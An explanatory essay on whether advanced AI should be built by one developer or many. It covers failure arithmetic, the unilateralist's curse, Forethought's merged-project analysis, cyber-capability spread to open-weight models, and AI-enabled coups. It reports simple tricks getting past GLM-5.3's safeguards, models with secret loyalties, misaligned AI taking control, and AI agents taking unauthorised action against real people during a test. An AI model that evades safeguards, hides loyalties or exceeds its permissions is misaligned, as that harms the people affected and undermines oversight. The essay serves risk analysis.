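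Outages and closed accounts fit the all-fail formula, because a hospital with accounts at ten companies loses service only if all ten stop serving it. The theft of a model that can help someone design a biological weapon fits the any-fail formula, because one stolen copy is enough. Some risks fall between the two, such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned system might do great damage alone, or other developers' systems might help to stop it.

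Correlation weakens both results.

| How ten developers fail | All ten fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |
| Half of each one's risk has a shared cause | 2.5% | 25% |
| All of the risk has a shared cause | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, there is a 2.5 percent chance that something common to all ten developers, such as a flaw in a training method, makes them all fail. The rest of each developer's risk is independent. Some shared risk is likely, since rival models often make the same mistakes. But a break-in at one company and a reckless manager at another would be separate failures.

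The two sides disagree mainly about another assumption in the arithmetic, that each developer's risk stays the same however many there are. Ten developers are as safe as one with a 5 percent risk only if each has a risk of about 0.5 percent, or if each has a 5 percent risk and the others can contain about nine in ten failures. Someone who prefers ten developers must believe that one of these conditions holds, or that a developer without rivals would be far more likely to fail.

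### The most optimistic developer decides

Careful developers with good intentions can still cause harm if each is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

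Suppose that publishing a certain model would have a value of −1 on some scale, so nobody should publish it. Nine developers each estimate the value, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and each publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly publish 16 percent of the time. With nine deciding independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 79 percent. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse.

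As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to what the others would decide. If the nine developers took a majority vote, they would wrongly publish less than 1 percent of the time.

Developers could also counter the curse without a vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that whether the curse affects a group of agents depends on how they reason. In the example, each developer could allow for the curse by publishing only if its estimate was above 1.1. The chance of a harmful release would fall from 79 to about 15 percent, and if the model's true value were +1, at least one developer would still publish it more than 99 percent of the time. However, if one of the nine kept the old standard, the chance of a harmful release would rise to 27 percent, and the developer with the most to gain from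 publishing would be the most tempted to keep it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends people who act without general consent. There is some support for this in medicine, where a majority of specialists might have voted against testing whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers. But a failed ulcer experiment would have done little lasting damage, whereas nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for restricting irreversible steps than for restricting independent research.

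### What a single project would change

The most detailed comparison of one developer with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought considers what would happen if the United States and its allies merged all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Having fewer AI developers would probably reduce racing. A company that expects a rival to release a model next month has a reason to skip a month of safety tests. A merged project would have no Western rival, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought points out that governments could also restrain a race by regulation. It adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

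The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs nine months to make a dangerous new system safe. Stopping for that long would lose it the lead. If pooling all its chips extended the lead to a year, it could pause and still be ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, which could cut the lead back to six months and bring both countries to the dangerous stage sooner. Forethought also expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, which could slow it down. People who want more time for safety research might welcome that.

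Security is another argument for merging AI projects. A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend, and the government would probably help to protect it. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks that merging would do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. The American government could also protect several separate companies, or require them to protect themselves.

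Fewer developers would also be easier to inspect. If ten developers each release two models a year, and an inspection team needs three months per model, the government needs five teams. One project releasing two models a year would need one team for half the year. But Forethought warns that a merger would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. If the government ran the project and employed the inspectors, it would be inspecting its own work.

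Forethought thinks merging projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, but it doesn't help a government that has to choose an arrangement before it knows how well it will be run.

Whether merging AI developers is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely one thinks misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that merging would cut this risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 3 percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, merging lowers it by only 2 points, so it's a mistake. If the chance is 50 percent, merging lowers it by 10 points, which clearly outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. Forethought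 estimates the risk from misalignment at below 10 percent, so someone more pessimistic could accept most of its reasoning and still favour a merger.

### How fast dangerous skills spread

When Forethought published its note, much of the danger from having many developers was hypothetical. By the end of 2026, there was strong evidence that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks and that this ability would soon spread beyond a few companies.

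Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break all the way through a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two newer models also broke through a much harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

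AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers couldn't get the same help. The simulation also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an ability like this could do great damage if even one developer released it without safeguards.

An earlier case shows how long such an ability can stay restricted. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. Then the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the paper. But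 Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, also met no refusals when they had GLM-5.3 build attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 per version, though the model failed against Chrome.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

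The estimate is counted back from October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap between the releases of comparable models is closer to four or five months. That agrees with AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a model with the hacking skills of GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027.

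In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that this progress has overtaken the debate about restricting access. The progress does mean that restrictions can only delay attackers from gaining such skills, but a delay of a few months can be valuable. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have fixed about a third of the original total after four months and just over half after seven.

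Merging Western developers would not have stopped Z.ai. Suppose five Western and five Chinese developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Merging the Western five into one cuts the chance of at least one disaster from 40 to about 26 percent. Most of the risk remains, and the benefit would be smaller if the merger led Chinese developers to hurry.

### A model that nobody can recall

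Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, nobody can withdraw it from an organisation that relies on it or from an attacker. AISI notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, ban users or recall the model. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

No licence or technical setting can let honest users keep a downloaded model permanently while taking it away from dishonest ones. But a hospital and an attacker don't usually need the same model. A small model that sorts referral letters makes the hospital more independent and adds little to anyone's ability to break into a power grid. The conflict between independence and safety is sharpest for people who defend computer networks, because they may need a model with the same skills that would make it dangerous if an attacker used it.

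A developer can also delay publication. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished its safety work. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of €100 million a year, but with a 2 percent chance of helping someone do €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is €200 million. If the developer offers the model only as an online service for the first six months, users lose €50 million of the benefits. If those six months of use would reveal three-quarters of such dangers in time to stop publication, the delay prevents €150 million of expected damage, so it is worthwhile. The delay prevents much less if a similar model is already available to download.

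Closed models can also become impossible to recall. If a thief copies the weights, the developer can shut down its own service but not the thief's copy. The ability to recall a model therefore depends on the developer's security, which is one reason to keep the most dangerous models in few places.

### A developer with no rivals

A world with one developer would be safe from careless rivals but would depend completely on that developer. If its AI were misaligned, no other system of similar ability could help detect the problem or stop it. If a small group took control of the company, or of the government department that supervised it, nobody else would have comparable technology to resist them with.

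In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many may refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this protection:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
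- A few people could keep the most powerful abilities, such as weapons design and hacking, for themselves.

A single project would make the third much easier, since everyone else would have weaker AI. Forethought expects it would also make secret loyalties easier to hide, because there would be fewer independent experts to find them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose an army buys its AI from one supplier, and there is a 2 percent chance that the AI has a secret loyalty. If the army divides the work equally among three suppliers with the same independent risk, and a coup needs at least two of the three systems, the chance that enough systems are disloyal for a coup falls to about 0.1 percent. But the chance that at least one system is disloyal rises to about 6 percent. Three suppliers are therefore safer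 if the army can survive one disloyal system, but more dangerous if a single disloyal system could launch missiles.

People who use AI to seize power could make it easier for a misaligned system to take control for itself. As a reader points out in a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, they have to trust the AI with that power and can't easily have other people supervise it. If this is right, concentrating AI to prevent one of these disasters could make both more likely.

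Others think some concentration is unavoidable. If advanced AI makes attacking much easier than defending, somebody must be strong enough to stop people from building the most dangerous systems. This is a good reason for governments to be able to enforce limits on AI, but it doesn't follow that the enforcer should also own the only advanced AI.

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar warned that AI could gradually give a small elite control over the most important political and economic decisions. One of Hadshar's suggestions is to give several branches of government access to the best AI. A parliament or court could then check the executive's claims with equally good tools, without adding more developers.

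### Few developers, many users and inspectors

A few developers could build AI while many organisations use, test or sell it. Forethought suggests that a single project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then provide private companies with models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell access to them. Customers could choose between suppliers, but every product would probably share some of the original model's errors, and the project could still cut off supply to all the companies.

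If several developers remained, a central body could decide who may train a much more capable model. Forethought also considers requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, to keep it from getting too far ahead. This would preserve competition near the frontier but give thieves more places to steal powerful weights from.

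Adding inspectors improves safety in a way that adding developers doesn't, because a dangerous flaw gets through only if every inspector misses it. If one new model in 20 has a dangerous flaw, and three inspectors each independently miss a fifth of such flaws, about one model in 2,500 would have a flaw that all three miss.

| | One model | Ten models from ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 5% | 40% |
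| Three inspectors who always miss the same flaws | 1% | 10% |
| Three inspectors who miss flaws independently | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The figures are the chances that at least one dangerous flaw gets through. Ten developers under independent inspection together pose much less risk than one developer that nobody inspects. This assumes that someone has the power to stop a release when an inspector finds a flaw.

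Inspectors add some risk, because they need access to models before anyone knows whether those models are safe. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Each extra testing site is another place where a similar incident could happen.

Governments could also share control of one project. Forethought has written a draft treaty for such a project in *An international project to develop AGI*, which it describes as work in progress. The main advantage is that no government could take over the project alone. Suppose three governments had to agree unanimously before training a more capable model, but any one of them could order a halt. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of falling under the control of people who wanted to misuse the project, the chance that all three did would be about 1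 in 8,000. The drawback is frequent interruption. If each government had an independent 10 percent chance per year of halting the project for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such halt in any given year would be 27 percent. Shared control also wouldn't protect against a flaw in the AI itself, because all three governments would rely on the same system.

### Knowledge without dangerous abilities

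Most knowledge diversity does not require more developers of powerful AI. A radiologist who reads scans unaided, an archive in Tamil or a small model trained on local farming records can help correct a widely used system's errors without helping anyone attack a computer network. The argument that having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will fail therefore counts mainly against one form of technological independence, in which every country or company builds its own frontier model. It hardly affects the case for keeping varied experts and sources.

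Biology is harder, because some of the knowledge is itself dangerous. Developers can remove selected material from a model's training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight protein models, reducing the dangerous abilities without doing much damage to the useful ones. But the protection might not survive if someone later trained the model on the missing material. A university could run such a model on its own machines for ordinary research, while anyone who needed the dangerous abilities would have to apply for access to a restricted system.

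Restricting a system works only if outsiders can't easily rebuild it. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information, such as the paper that describes them. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to the original tool will achieve little while the paper remains public.
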